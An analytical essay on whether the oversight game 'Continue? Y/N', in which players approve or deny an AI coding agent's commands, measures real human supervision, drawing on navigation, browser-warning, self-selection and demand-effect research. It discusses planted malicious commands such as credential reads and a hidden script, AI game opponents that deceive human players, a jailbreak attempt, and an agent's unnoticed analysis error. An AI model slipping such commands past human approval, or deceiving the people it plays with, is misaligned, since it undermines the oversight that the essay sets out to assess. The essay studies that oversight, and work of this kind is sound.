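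Other failures never appear as a single bad command. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where an agent had to compare how fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group, and its answer happened to fall within the accepted range. The scientists found the mistake only when they went back over the agent's steps. Catching this kind of error is a large part of overseeing an agent, and a game made of yes-or-no prompts doesn't test it. Someone can therefore score poorly in the game and still be a good overseer, and a high score may overstate a player's ability to oversee agents.

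### Why the two miss rates differ

The game's miss rate and the testers' are about 53 percentage points apart. The table lists the differences between the two set-ups that could help explain the gap. The last column is a judgement about whether each difference would raise or lower the game's miss rate relative to the study's.

| Difference | "Continue? Y/N" | Anthropic's study | Likely effect on the game's miss rate |
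|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Judging commands | Coding, with prompts as interruptions | Lower |
| Warning | Players know that some commands are dangerous | Testers did not know that approvals mattered | Lower |
| Frequency of threats | About one command in three | One prompt per session | Lower |
| Number of prompts | About ten per run | More than 50 in some sessions | Lower |
| Feedback | Lost points and a short freeze after each error | None reported | Lower |
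| Blocking everything | Catches every threat and earns a joke title | Would probably stall the coding task | Lower |
| People | Volunteers, many from a programmers' forum | Testers hired and paid through a vendor | Probably lower |
| Time limit | 60 seconds | None reported | Higher |
| Kind of threat | 37 threats, some hidden inside scripts | Clearly dangerous commands | Higher |
| Context | Commands from unrelated jobs, with a short log | One continuous coding session | Unclear |
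| Calculation | Average over three or four threats per run, with repeat plays | One decision per tester | Probably small |

Most of the differences favour the players, so it is no surprise that they did better. The data can't show how much each difference contributed, because the set-ups differ in all of these ways at once.

The warning is probably one of the larger ones. The launch post on scalex.dev tells players that they are "the last line of defense" and asks how well they can tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. A developer in the middle of fixing a bug gets no such reminder. Wauters recognises the difference between a minute of this and a working day, and writes that players probably did better than auto mode's 17% miss rate, but that such a performance is "hard to keep up all day". (The first half of this was too generous, since the average player missed twice as many.)

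The gap looks even larger when the threats are similar. Anthropic describes its planted commands as clearly dangerous, and players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands. If the planted commands resembled `rm -rf /`, the fairer comparison is between the players' 11.7% and the testers' 86.4%. The most likely explanation is that the testers had come to write code and mostly did not read the prompt, whereas the players had nothing else to read.

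Some testers may also not have known what the command did. The announcement calls them "professional testers", while Anthropic's chart caption calls them "paid developers". People who test software for a living may use a terminal much less than people who follow links from Hacker News. If so, part of the 86.4% is due to ignorance rather than inattention, and experienced developers would do better.

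In most respects, the tester study resembles work more than the game does. Its testers had a job to finish, the prompts got in the way, and threats were rare. But neither the testers nor the players had anything of their own to lose. A tester could reasonably assume that nobody would let a paid stranger destroy anything valuable, and might have been more careful with a laptop that held their own family photographs. Researchers in other fields have tested whether people take more care when the risk is their own.

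### Sea Hero Quest in the street

Sea Hero Quest, a phone game about navigation, is one of the few public games whose makers have compared how people play with how they find their way in real life. In *Virtual navigation tested on a mobile app*, Coutrot, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) had people play the game and then walk around a city.

In the game, the player studies a map and then steers a boat to a series of numbered buoys from memory. In the street version, participants had up to a minute to memorise a map of a few streets, then had to find a series of doors in the right order while a GPS device recorded their route. The researchers tested 23 young adults in London and 26 in Paris, each of whom walked six routes. They measured performance by the distance each person travelled, adjusted for the number of doors they found.

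People who took shorter routes in the game tended to take shorter routes in the street. The correlation was 0.46 in London and 0.57 in Paris, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures suggests that game performance accounted for between a fifth and a third of the differences in people's street routes. This is a good result for a phone game, but most of the differences had other causes.

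Coutrot and colleagues also checked that they weren't just measuring skill at phone games. In the training level, players can see the goal from the start and only have to learn the controls. Scores on this level had almost no relationship to performance in the street (0.06), while scores on the hardest level had a clear one (0.44). The maker of an oversight game could run a similar check by adding a round that tests only how fast people can read and press a key. If scores in that round predicted the miss rate, the game would partly be measuring that speed.

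A second task did not transfer as well. In the game, players followed a winding river and then shot a flare back towards their starting point. In the street, they followed a researcher around several corners and pointed back to where they had begun. In Paris, the relationship between the two scores was weak and could have been due to chance. Coutrot and colleagues suggest that the game's scoring, which gave one, two or three stars, may have been too crude to detect small differences. Whatever the reason, one task in a game can be valid while another in the same game is not. We can therefore tell very little about whether RogueAI or "Continue? Y/N" works from the fact that it is a game.

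Even the successful task was better at identifying good navigators than at measuring their ability. Men outperformed women by 0.89 standard deviations in the game and 0.59 in the street. With only 49 people, the difference between those two gaps could be due to chance, but a later study of older people found a much larger difference between game and street.

*Predicting real-world navigation performance from a virtual navigation task in older adults* (Goodroe, Fernandez Velasco and colleagues, 2025) repeated the London test with 20 people aged 54 to 74. On the game's hardest level, only one of the 20 (5%) finished before an arrow appeared to help them, compared with 47% of the younger group. On the hardest route in the street, the older group reached 79% of the doors and the younger group reached 74%. The game would have badly underestimated how well these older people could find their way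 around London.

Goodroe and colleagues offer several explanations. Some of the older participants checked whether door numbers were odd or even to work out which side of the road to search, which is only possible in a real street. They had probably also used more paper maps. And people in their sixties and seventies who volunteer to walk around London for two hours are likely to be unusually fit and alert. The door-number trick has a parallel in software. An experienced developer may know that a particular folder contains nothing important, or check a suspicious script in another window. A game in which players can't do these things will make experienced people look worse than they are.

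The game's ranking of the older people was also doubtful. Scores on one level of medium difficulty had a correlation of 0.41 with performance in the street, while scores on the other three levels had no notable correlation. Goodroe and colleagues reasonably suggest that a test can't separate people if nearly everyone passes or nearly everyone fails. But testing four levels made it more likely that one would correlate by chance, and the confidence interval for the 0.41 correlation includes zero.

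### Passwords and browser warnings

Navigation has little to do with security, and getting lost is about equally harmless in a phone game and in Covent Garden. Two studies of online security are closer to an approval decision, because people had to choose between finishing a task and heeding a sign of danger.

For *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues recruited 67 customers of one bank around Harvard University and paid them US$25 each to look things up on the bank's website. Thirty-nine played a doctor with an invented account, and 20 of them also read that the doctor worried about keeping the password safe. The remaining 28 participants used their own accounts.

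As participants logged in for the last three tasks, the researchers showed them increasingly obvious signs of an attack, although the connection was secure throughout. They first removed the browser's signs of a secure connection, such as the lock icon. Next they removed the picture that each customer had chosen to recognise the genuine site. Finally, they replaced the login page with a full-page warning that advised people not to continue. The table shows how many people entered the password anyway, leaving out those whose behaviour the researchers could not verify.

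| Sign of an attack | Playing a role | Using their own account |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of a secure connection | 36 of 36 (100%) | 27 of 27 (100%) |
| Chosen picture missing | 35 of 35 (100%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| Full-page warning | 22 of 35 (63%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |

People took more care with their own passwords than with the doctor's. The researchers scored each person by how many signs they ignored before stopping, and the difference between the role-players and the own-account group was statistically significant (p = 0.037). But this evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the role-players who weren't given the extra paragraph about security did not differ significantly from the own-account group (p = 0.184). Those who did read the paragraph were, if anything, the least careful, with 71% entering the password after the warning, though this could easily be chance. On the other hand,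 the researchers left out three people in the own-account group who said they had entered their passwords although the computer recorded that they hadn't. If those three really stopped at the warning, the true gap was a little larger.

Players of an oversight game and Anthropic's testers are in much the same position as the role-players, since the files they risk belong to nobody. If the same effect applies to them, both groups have higher miss rates than they would if they faced the same prompts on their own computers.

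Even the people who used their own accounts were sitting in a Harvard classroom, using the researchers' laptop. andrewpatrick.ca's *Commentary on new usable security research* objects that the researchers overlooked the psychology of taking part in research, and so overestimated how often people ignore these signs in real life. This seems likely, because a participant might well assume that a university would not let anyone steal their password, and would have wanted to complete the task they were being paid for.

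Browser makers could test this suspicion because browsers can record what people do at home. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used telemetry from Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox to study 25.4 million security warnings shown during ordinary browsing. For each type of warning, they measured the clickthrough rate, the share of warnings that people dismissed to continue to the site.

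Browsers show one type of warning when they can't confirm that a site is what it claims to be. In earlier laboratory studies, 55% to 80% of people clicked through Firefox's version, compared with 33.0% in the telemetry. The comparison isn't exact because the laboratories used slightly older versions of the warning, but participants' own accounts suggest that the laboratory setting raised the rate. In one of the studies, more than 40% said the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

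The gap is more impressive because most of these warnings are probably false alarms. A badly configured website can trigger one without an attacker, and a user who recognises this and continues has not made a mistake. People at home therefore had good reasons to click through, but did so less often than people in laboratories. The telemetry came only from users who had agreed to share data. Akhawe and Felt thought these users might care less about privacy and be more likely to click through, in which case the rate for all users would be lower still.

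Warnings about malicious software and fake websites are a cleaner test. Nearly all of them are correct, so clicking through one is almost always a mistake, and the clickthrough rate is close to a real miss rate. In Firefox, users clicked through 7.2% of malicious software warnings and 9.1% of fake website warnings, and in Chrome they clicked through 23.2% and 18.0%. All four rates are below the game's 33.7% and far below the testers' 86.4%.

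Developers may not do as well at permission prompts as users do at browser warnings. A browser warning fills the screen with a message that the site is dangerous, so the user only has to believe it. A permission prompt looks the same whether the command is `git status` or an attempt to steal a password, and the user has to work out which it is. The browser figures show that people can take security decisions seriously outside the laboratory, but not that they will notice a danger that nothing on the screen points out.

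There is also no single real-life rate for a game to match. Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of the warnings about a site's identity, more than twice the rate for Firefox. Akhawe and Felt could not fully explain the difference, but one likely cause is that Firefox stores a user's decision to accept a faulty site, whereas Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. They imagine someone who leaves one faulty site but visits another nine times. Firefox would record one clickthrough out of two warnings (50%) and Chrome nine out of ten (90%), although the person behaved identically. Claude Code's option to stop asking about a command should lower its approval rate in the same way. Approving a command a hundred times adds a hundred approvals to the total, while choosing that option adds at most one.

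### Rankings and levels

In all of this research, the artificial setting was a poor guide to how often people succeed or fail outside it. Older people did very badly in Sea Hero Quest but did fine in London. Role-players gave away passwords they might have protected if the passwords had been their own. People in laboratories clicked through warnings that they would more often have heeded at home. The artificial setting made people look worse each time, but the size of the effect varied too much for a standard correction. For "Continue? Y/N", it is uncertain even whether players look worse or better than they would at work. The absence of real stakes probably makes them miss more threats, while the warning and the high number of threats probably make them miss fewer.

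Rankings have a better record, but it matters what is ranked. Sea Hero Quest ranked people, and those who navigated well in the game tended to navigate well in real streets. An employer could use a game with that property to find out who needs training. Wauters's claim, however, is about which commands are easiest to miss. A game could identify careless people well and still be wrong about the commands, so the success of Sea Hero Quest gives Wauters's claim only limited support.

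The bank study is more helpful here because it included several signs of danger. Everyone, whether playing a role or using their own account, ignored the missing lock, and nearly everyone ignored the missing picture. Playing a role changed how many people stopped, but the full-page warning had the most effect in both groups. Schechter and colleagues caution against comparing the signs with one another, because everyone saw them in the same order and may have grown more suspicious each time. Still, some signs were much more visible than others, so the order probably isn't the whole explanation.

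Smaller differences are less reliable. Akhawe and Felt describe two laboratory studies that compared Firefox's identity warning with Internet Explorer 7's on a bank's website. In the first, by Sunshine and colleagues, 55% of people clicked through Firefox's warning and 90% clicked through Internet Explorer's. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the study with a more representative group, the figures were 80% for Firefox and 72% for Internet Explorer. If the order can reverse between two laboratory studies, it can also reverse between a game and an office.

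By this standard, the game's most trustworthy result is the threefold gap between attempts to read credentials and attempts to wipe the machine. The order of credential reading and exfiltration deserves no confidence, because they are less than two points apart and a slightly different choice of commands could reverse them.

The game's ranking doesn't fully match the survey by Wu and colleagues. In the survey, 21% of developers said they often approved access to secrets and other sensitive files without close review, the lowest figure for any of the seven types of action. The highest was 36%, for access to the internet and outside services. In the game, however, the category that includes reading credentials had the highest miss rate. Developers may be less careful with secrets than they think. Or they may be careful when they notice that a file is secret, but `cat ~/.aws/credentials` goes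 by too quickly in a 60-second game for them to notice. A toolmaker deciding where to put the most prominent warning would choose credential files based on the game, but network access based on the survey.

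## Who chooses to play

Even if every player approved and denied commands as they would at work, the game's averages would describe only the people who played. Self-selection bias arises when people's reasons for taking part in a study are related to what it measures. For example, a developer who is sick of permission prompts may be more likely than others both to click on a game about them and to approve commands unread. This bias can affect who hears of a game, starts it, finishes it or plays it again.

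### Hearing of the game and starting it

"Continue? Y/N" found many of its players through Hacker News. The HN Arcade's *Issue #11* (2026), a newsletter about games posted on the site, called it the "runaway HN hit of the week" with 376 points. The newsletter suggested forwarding the issue to a developer friend who needed a break.

Such publicity attracts programmers, but not necessarily those who supervise agents. In the Wirbelwind thread, one player blamed a score of −187 on never having used an AI agent for a programming project. Another keeps the agent in a container, which separates it from the rest of the computer, and lets it do nearly everything without asking. A third uses a tool that rarely shows a permission prompt. None of the three seems to make many approval decisions, so we can learn little from their mistakes about people who do.

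Self-selection could raise or lower the miss rate. Regular Hacker News readers probably know shell commands better than most developers, which would lower it. People who clicked because the title mentioned permission fatigue may be the ones who suffer from it, which would raise the rate. Wauters's posts mention no background questions that could separate the two groups. The 40,000 runs may also include fewer Hacker News readers than the thread suggests, because the statistics started late.

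RogueAI's players had to attend a science festival, stop at the game's stand and be willing to question two chatbots on a shared computer. Candussio and colleagues acknowledge that students and professors from two departments helped to promote and run the game. Some visitors may have come because they knew these helpers. People who dislike chatbots or have no interest in science festivals are probably missing from the sample. Friends and relatives could also help each other at the shared computer, so some verdicts may have come from groups.

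### Finishing

RogueAI lost few people along the way, with 415 of 467 sessions (89%) ending in a verdict. A longer game can lose nearly everyone.

So Long Sucker is a game of alliances that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950, and winning it requires betraying an ally. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026) describes a public version in which one person plays against three AI opponents that make promises and often break them. Over 31 days in January and February 2026, people started 6,047 sessions. They played at least one turn in 3,505 sessions, reached turn 20 in 1,117, and completed 605 games.

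People won 535 of the 605 completed games (88.4%), and the article concludes that AI deception doesn't yet work on humans. People may have quit when they were losing, which would leave mostly winners among those who finished. As evidence against this, the article cites the 2,900 games that people abandoned after at least one turn. The human had already been knocked out in only 20 of them (0.7%).

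This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 98.1% of the abandoned games ended before anyone had been knocked out. Some players who quit may already have been losing badly, while others may have been bored or, as the article suggests, waiting for a stuck AI opponent. The win rate was similar in short and long games (86.5% to 91.2%), but that comparison includes only finished games.

If every abandoned game had ended in a loss, people would have won 15% of the 3,505 games in which they took a turn. If every one had ended in a win, they would have won 98%. Neither is likely. Four equally good players would each win 25% of games, and for the overall rate to fall that low, people would have had to win only 12% of the games they abandoned. So people probably did beat these AI opponents, but the 88.4% win rate could be much too high because it leaves out the abandoned games.

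A run of "Continue? Y/N" takes only a minute, so dropout is probably less of a problem. But the time limit gives some players more influence than others. The 64.7% miss rate for `npm run analyze` is a share of decisions, and someone who answers quickly makes more decisions in a minute than someone who reads carefully. If quick players are also careless, the miss rates for individual commands will be too high. The freeze after each error has the opposite effect, because it slows down players who make mistakes. The 33.7% headline figure avoids this problem because it is an average over runs, and each run counts once.

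### Playing again, and not playing at all

In the launch post on scalex.dev, Wauters invites readers to find out their high score, which gives them a reason to play more than once. The results post uses "runs", "sessions" and "players" almost interchangeably, and the So Long Sucker article similarly describes 605 completed games as "605 humans". Ten runs by one person provide less information about developers than single runs by ten people.

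Replays also change what a game measures, because players learn the answers. In "Continue? Y/N", players find out when they have approved a malicious command. The game has 37 threats and shows three or four in a typical run. If it picks them at random, someone who has played ten times will have seen about 60% of them, so a high score by then partly reflects memory. RogueAI reassigns the roles for each replay, but a returning player already knows the story and may have read a transcript that reveals the liar.

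Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) handled this problem well in *DiG-bench*. They built 70 text games mainly to test AI models, which have to discover each game's rules, and invited people to play too. People could replay a game, but the researchers reported only first attempts, by players who had never taken a step in that game before.

Battleday and colleagues recruited players through their own networks and puzzle communities, so their players were not typical. But they used the results only to confirm that people could beat the games, and explicitly not to study human behaviour in general. One winner per game is enough to show that it can be beaten, however unusual the winner is. An oversight game can similarly show, without a representative sample, that some people will approve `npm run analyze` when the malicious script is printed just above the prompt.

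A few people sent invented results straight to the server of the game "Continue? Y/N", including a score of 92,573 for reviewing 465 commands in 60 seconds, or nearly eight a second. One such entry would raise the mean score of 40,000 runs by about two points but leave the median unchanged. Entries like this are easy to spot and delete. A forged result claiming 12 reviewed commands would be much harder to catch, although there is no obvious reason to submit one.

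Other people did play but were not trying to answer well. One player in the Wirbelwind thread approved everything as fast as possible, in the role of an engineer who likes to "move fast and break things". Some of the 7% who approved every command may have been doing the same. In So Long Sucker, 12 of the 507 players who used the chat tried to take control of their AI opponents, one of them by writing "JAILBREAK JAILBREAK JAILBREAK", which didn't work.

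### How much self-selection could matter

It is tempting to think that 40,000 runs are so many that these problems average out. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why they do not. The error of a sample mean, meaning the difference between the average in the sample and the average in the whole population, is exactly

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome (how much people differ), and ρ is the correlation between taking part and the outcome. If people who miss threats are as likely to play as everyone else, ρ and the error are both zero.

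The formula can be proved using two numbers for each developer. R is 1 if they played and 0 if they did not. G is the outcome, which might be 1 if they would approve a certain threat and 0 if they would deny it. The players' average of G is the population average of R × G divided by the population average of R, which is f. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G divided by f. The covariance is the correlation of R and G multiplied by their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so dividing by f gives the formula.

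Suppose there are 20 million developers and the 40,000 plays came from 40,000 different developers, so that f is 0.002. Suppose also that a third of all developers would approve a certain threat, which makes σ about 0.47, and that the correlation between approving it and playing is 0.005. The square root is 22.3, so the error is 0.005 × 22.3 × 0.47, or 5.3 percentage points. The game's measured miss rate would be 38.6%, when the true rate was 33.3%.

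A random sample of only 80 developers would typically be off by the same amount. Meng's formula for the equivalent sample size is f / (1 − f) divided by ρ², which here gives 80. Someone who mistook the players for a random sample would calculate a margin of error of less than half a point, and would be confident of a figure that was wrong by more than ten times as much. The result depends heavily on the correlation:

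| Correlation between playing and missing the threat | Error in the miss rate | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 points | About 2,000 |
| 0.005 | 5.3 points | About 80 |
| 0.01 | 10.5 points | About 20 |

When hardly anyone plays, a correlation of 0.005 is not as small as it sounds. In this example, it means that about 23 in every 10,000 developers who would approve the threat played the game, compared with 18 in every 10,000 who would deny it, so the first group was about a quarter more likely to play. A difference of that size, in either direction, seems quite possible for a game that spread largely through one forum.

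The figure of 0.005 comes from Meng's analysis of a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election. Comparing the survey with the actual vote, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering the survey and voting for Trump, so Trump's voters were slightly less likely than others to answer. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people would have been about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Permission prompts will have no equivalent of the vote count to compare with, and the correlation can't be calculated from the players' data alone, because everyone in the data played. The 80 therefore illustrates a possible problem with the game's figures but does not estimate its size.

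The result also depends on the size of the population. If only two million developers answer permission prompts, and all the players are among them, then with the same correlation the data are about as accurate as a random sample of 800 people. The formula assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct, so any difference between how people behave in a game and at work is a further source of error.

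Self-selection may distort comparisons between threats less than it distorts the miss rates themselves. If careless people are more likely to play, the miss rates for `rm -rf /` and `cat ~/.aws/credentials` will both be too high, and some of the error will cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. This lends some support to Wauters's claim that the game is better at ranking threats. But it holds only if self-selection affects both miss rates about equally. Players from a forum where people trade stories about `rm -rf /`, for example, might be unusually good at spotting that command.

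### Volunteers and recruits compared

A few researchers have given the same task to volunteers and to people they recruited. *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) used a public website where people judged whether short videos were real or deepfakes, in which AI has altered someone's face or speech. The study compared 9,188 people who found the site on their own with 304 recruits from Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies.

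The visitors were right 69% of the time and the recruits 66%. Distorting the videos also affected both groups about equally. Turning them upside down lowered accuracy by about five percentage points among visitors and four among recruits. Misaligning the two halves of the faces lowered it by about seven and six points, respectively, and covering the eyes lowered it by about four in both groups.

All but three of the recruits watched 20 videos, while only about one visitor in ten watched 17 or more. Visitors who watched at least ten were right 72% of the time, three percentage points more than visitors overall. Groh and colleagues found no evidence that people improved with practice, so the visitors who stayed longer were probably better to begin with. An analysis restricted to the most dedicated players of an oversight game could therefore overstate how well players in general do.

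Volunteers did less well in a later experiment. In *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) asked 501 recruits and 41,313 visitors to tell real speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump from fabricated ones. They told everyone that half of the speeches were fake.

| Form of the speech | Recruits correct | Visitors correct |
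|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 43% |
| Silent video | 64–69% | 65% |
| Audio | 81% | 74% |
| Video with sound | 85–86% | 82–83% |

Website visitors and recruits both found transcripts hardest and video with sound easiest. But the visitors did worse than guessing on transcripts, and the gap between transcripts and video was about 40 points for them and 29 for the recruits. Results from the volunteer visitors alone would have put the formats in the right order but overstated how much video helped.

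Another worry is that the visitors did better than the recruits in one experiment and worse in the other, although the same kind of people might be expected to visit both. A game's maker therefore has no obvious correction to borrow. Even a small gap between volunteers and paid recruits would not show that the volunteers' figure is accurate, since people who sign up for paid studies are self-selected too.

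The case for volunteers is stronger when the aim is to detect an effect. *LabintheWild* (Reinecke and Gajos, 2015) describes a website that offers participants in experiments personalised feedback instead of money. The score at the end of an oversight game is a similar reward. Three of the site's experiments reproduced earlier laboratory results with data of comparable quality, and the site can reach people from more countries and backgrounds than a laboratory usually does.

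People's reasons for playing can still affect the data. Jun, Hsieh and Reinecke (2017) state their main finding in their title, *Types of Motivation Affect Study Selection, Attention, and Dropouts in Online Experiments*. Someone who plays "Continue? Y/N" to beat a colleague's score may therefore read the commands differently from someone who wants to learn about security, and may be more or less likely to play again.

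### The trouble with paying people

Defenders of public games can fairly reply that paid recruitment has its own problems. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of the 583 submissions to their paid survey. They removed 251 for being too fast (under 13 minutes), 43 duplicates, 38 incomplete submissions, 27 from people who failed an attention check, five from respondents that identified themselves as bots or language models, seven after reading them (one included an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:"), and nine for other reasons.

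Almost all the submissions that Wu and colleagues discarded came from people they reached through social media posts and referrals. They kept only 124 of 492 (25%) from this group, compared with 79 of 91 (87%) from Prolific. Both groups could earn the same amount, so payment alone does not explain the difference. The problem seems to be combining a public link with a reward. A game has the public link but pays nothing, which removes the main reason to submit junk. The people who still cheat want a place on the scoreboard, and they tend to draw attention to themselves.

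Screening can introduce its own bias. People who tested the survey took a median of 24 minutes, so most of the responses that took under 13 minutes were probably careless. But in the researchers' statistical model, a response of about 13 minutes was equally likely to belong to the fast group or the slow one, so they may have excluded some honest people who read quickly. The problem would be worse in an oversight game, because screening could remove people who approve a command in half a second without reading it, and the game is supposed to measure that kind of carelessness.

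### What a game could ask and check

The most useful question to ask players is how often they answer permission prompts at work. Wu and colleagues also asked about programming experience, job, and how long people had used agents. With a few such answers, Wauters could have reported a separate miss rate for people who use coding agents every day and left out those who had never tried one. Researchers could also give more weight to groups underrepresented among players, though this can't correct for a difference that nobody asked about.

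Wu and colleagues put their background questions near the end, because asking people about themselves first may influence their other answers. A game could do the same and also ask whether players had answered as they would at work. This would identify some of those who were playing a reckless character. Anyone who closed the page early would not see these questions, so the game should also count how many people open, start and finish it.

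The server's records could deal with many of the false and repeated entries:

- A random code stored in the player's browser would let the maker analyse first runs separately. It would miss people who switched devices or cleared their browser, but most people wouldn't bother.
- If the server sent out the commands one at a time and timed the answers itself, nobody could claim to have reviewed 465 of them in a minute.
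- Recording which site each player came from would show whether visitors from Hacker News did better than others. The So Long Sucker article reports such a check and found a similar win rate for every source of visitors.

None of this turns volunteers into a random sample, but even a small random sample can be useful. Suppose a company chose 100 of its developers at random and persuaded nearly all of them to play. Their average would typically differ by chance from the average for all its developers by about five points. That estimate would be no more accurate than the one from the 40,000 plays in the worked example, but the company would at least know how large its error was likely to be.

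## How the game format and knowing it is a test change decisions

Even a random sample of developers would know they were playing a game. They would expect some commands to be dangerous, play against a clock and lose points for mistakes, none of which happens when an agent interrupts them at work. Psychologists have worried about part of this problem for decades, because people who know they are in a study often work out its purpose and change their behaviour to fit it.

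### Orne's "good subject"

The classic account is Orne's *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962). Orne describes asking some acquaintances for a favour and, when they agreed, telling them to do five push-ups. They were amazed and asked why. Others, who had agreed to take part in an experiment, were told to do the same push-ups and typically asked where to do them.

Orne's group then looked for a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. They gave each participant about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 sums on every sheet, and took away their watch. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. In another version, people had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they still carried on for several hours. Afterwards they said it must have been an endurance test or something similar.

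Orne concluded that participants want the study to succeed and try to be a "good subject", partly by behaving in ways that support the hypothesis. Demand characteristics are the cues that reveal the hypothesis, from campus rumours to the procedure itself, and a demand effect is the change in behaviour they cause. The evidence was informal, with three or four people in each group, so it is a weak guide to how common or large these effects are.

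Orne also suspected that a cue works best when it isn't too obvious, because someone who sees exactly what the researcher hopes for may lean the other way in order to be honest. The effect of the cues in "Continue? Y/N" is therefore hard to guess. The launch post on scalex.dev offers players a "permission fatigue rating", which suggests they will do badly, but it also calls them the last line of defence, which encourages them to do well. A player who agrees with Wauters about permission prompts might click carelessly to make the point, while another might read every line to disprove it.

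### How large demand effects are

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, measured demand effects by creating them on purpose. About 19,000 people took part online in one of 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, investing in a risky project or pressing two keys alternately for ten minutes. Some read a weak hint: "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will invest more" than they normally would. Others read the same sentence with "less". In a stronger version, the researchers told people that they would "do us a favor" by investing more, or less.

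This assumes that an ordinary experiment gives people weaker hints than these. If so, the average behavior of people with no wish to please anyone lies between the averages of the "more" and "less" groups. With the weak hints, those averages were only 0.13 standard deviations apart, and in most tasks the gap could have been due to chance. With the strong hints, they were about 0.6 standard deviations apart, and in one task more than 1.

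For a yes-or-no decision that a third of people get wrong, one standard deviation is about 47 percentage points. Gaps of the same size in an oversight game would therefore be about 6 points for a weak hint and 28 for a strong one. A 28-point gap might change people's minds about permission prompts, but a 6-point gap would not.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people. One tested whether people prefer a news story from an outlet that favours their own party. Telling randomly selected respondents the hypothesis did not make their answers more likely to support it. The researchers also offered some people an extra 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus increased the measured effect by 14 percentage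 points in one experiment and by about five in another, although the smaller increase was borderline. The bonus had no detectable effect on people recruited through the survey company Qualtrics.

Later work is also mostly reassuring. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* bases its finding on the same method, telling some participants the hypothesis. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that their likely impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. But the effects vary widely between studies. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies and finds an average shift of 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis. It predicts that the shift in a new study could range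 from 0.89 standard deviations towards the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it.

### Why an oversight game is different

Mummolo and Peterson studied differences between groups, and a cue that moves both groups equally leaves the difference alone. de Quidt and colleagues make this explicit. If D₁ and D₀ are the demand effects in the two groups, then

observed difference = true difference + (D₁ − D₀)

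If the demand effects D₁ and D₀ are equal, they cancel. The game's 33.7% miss rate is an average for a single group, so all of the demand effect stays in the figure. A comparison between two kinds of threat is safer. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, deliberately pushed the two sides of four classic comparisons in opposite directions and found no sign that this could remove the result or reverse its direction. That gives some support to Wauters's claim that the game can rank threats, although the comparisons came from behavioural economics rather than security.

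Survey respondents also have to work out what the researcher wants, and many don't try. Even among those who had just read the hypothesis, a sizeable share could not pick it out of a list a few minutes later. *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) gives one explanation, which it attributes to Sood, that surveys show no demand effects because respondents aren't paying attention. Someone who chooses to play a one-minute game is probably concentrating hard. The rules also state the aim and the score rewards it, so the closest comparison in Mummolo and Peterson's work is the 25-cent bonus, the only condition that sometimes changed the results.

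Wanting to do well does not always improve performance, however. People can give a stranger more money just by deciding to, but they cannot recognise a malicious script that way. RogueAI's players knew that one of the chatbots might be lying and had no time limit, yet they did little better than guessing. A suspicious player can always refuse more often, so knowing that the game contains threats should lower the miss rate and raise over-blocking. Consistent with this, players of "Continue? Y/N" refused several ordinary commands more than 40% of the time. Without a group that had no warning, however, it is impossible to tell how much of that over-blocking the warning caused.

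### The clock, the points and the rest

The time limit should raise the miss rate. A typical run has about ten commands, which leaves about six seconds for each, including any time lost to errors. One player in the Wirbelwind thread knew what a command to delete the Projects folder would do, but approved it after misreading the agent's description in a hurry. Time pressure can also lead players to refuse commands. Another player denied everything that didn't look safe at a glance and reported finishing in the top 18%.

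Points affect how suspicious a player should be before refusing. Suppose that approving a threat costs M points, blocking a safe command costs B, and the player thinks there is a probability p that the command is a threat. Approving then costs pM on average and denying costs (1 − p)B, so the player does better to deny whenever

p > B / (B + M)

If the penalties for approving a threat and denying a safe command are equal, the player should deny any command that is more likely than not to be a threat. If the penalty for approving a threat is three times as large, the player should deny any command with more than a 25% chance of being one. A designer can therefore change the miss rate by changing the penalties, even if players get no better at spotting threats. Compared with no score at all, points probably lower the miss rate because they give players a reason to read. But players also score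 more by getting through more commands, which encourages them to read less.

The pause after an error should lower the miss rate slightly because careless guesses waste the player's time. The player who approved everything as fast as possible complained that the warnings about malicious commands slowed things down. But a player who has lost several seconds to pauses may rush the remaining commands.

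Instant feedback should also lower the miss rate, since players find out during the run what counts as a threat. A developer who lets an agent send a password to a stranger may not find out for months. But players can also draw the wrong lesson from feedback. One player blocked `npm run build` and was told this was a mistake. That player could naturally conclude that commands beginning with `npm run` are safe, and would then wrongly approve `npm run analyze`.

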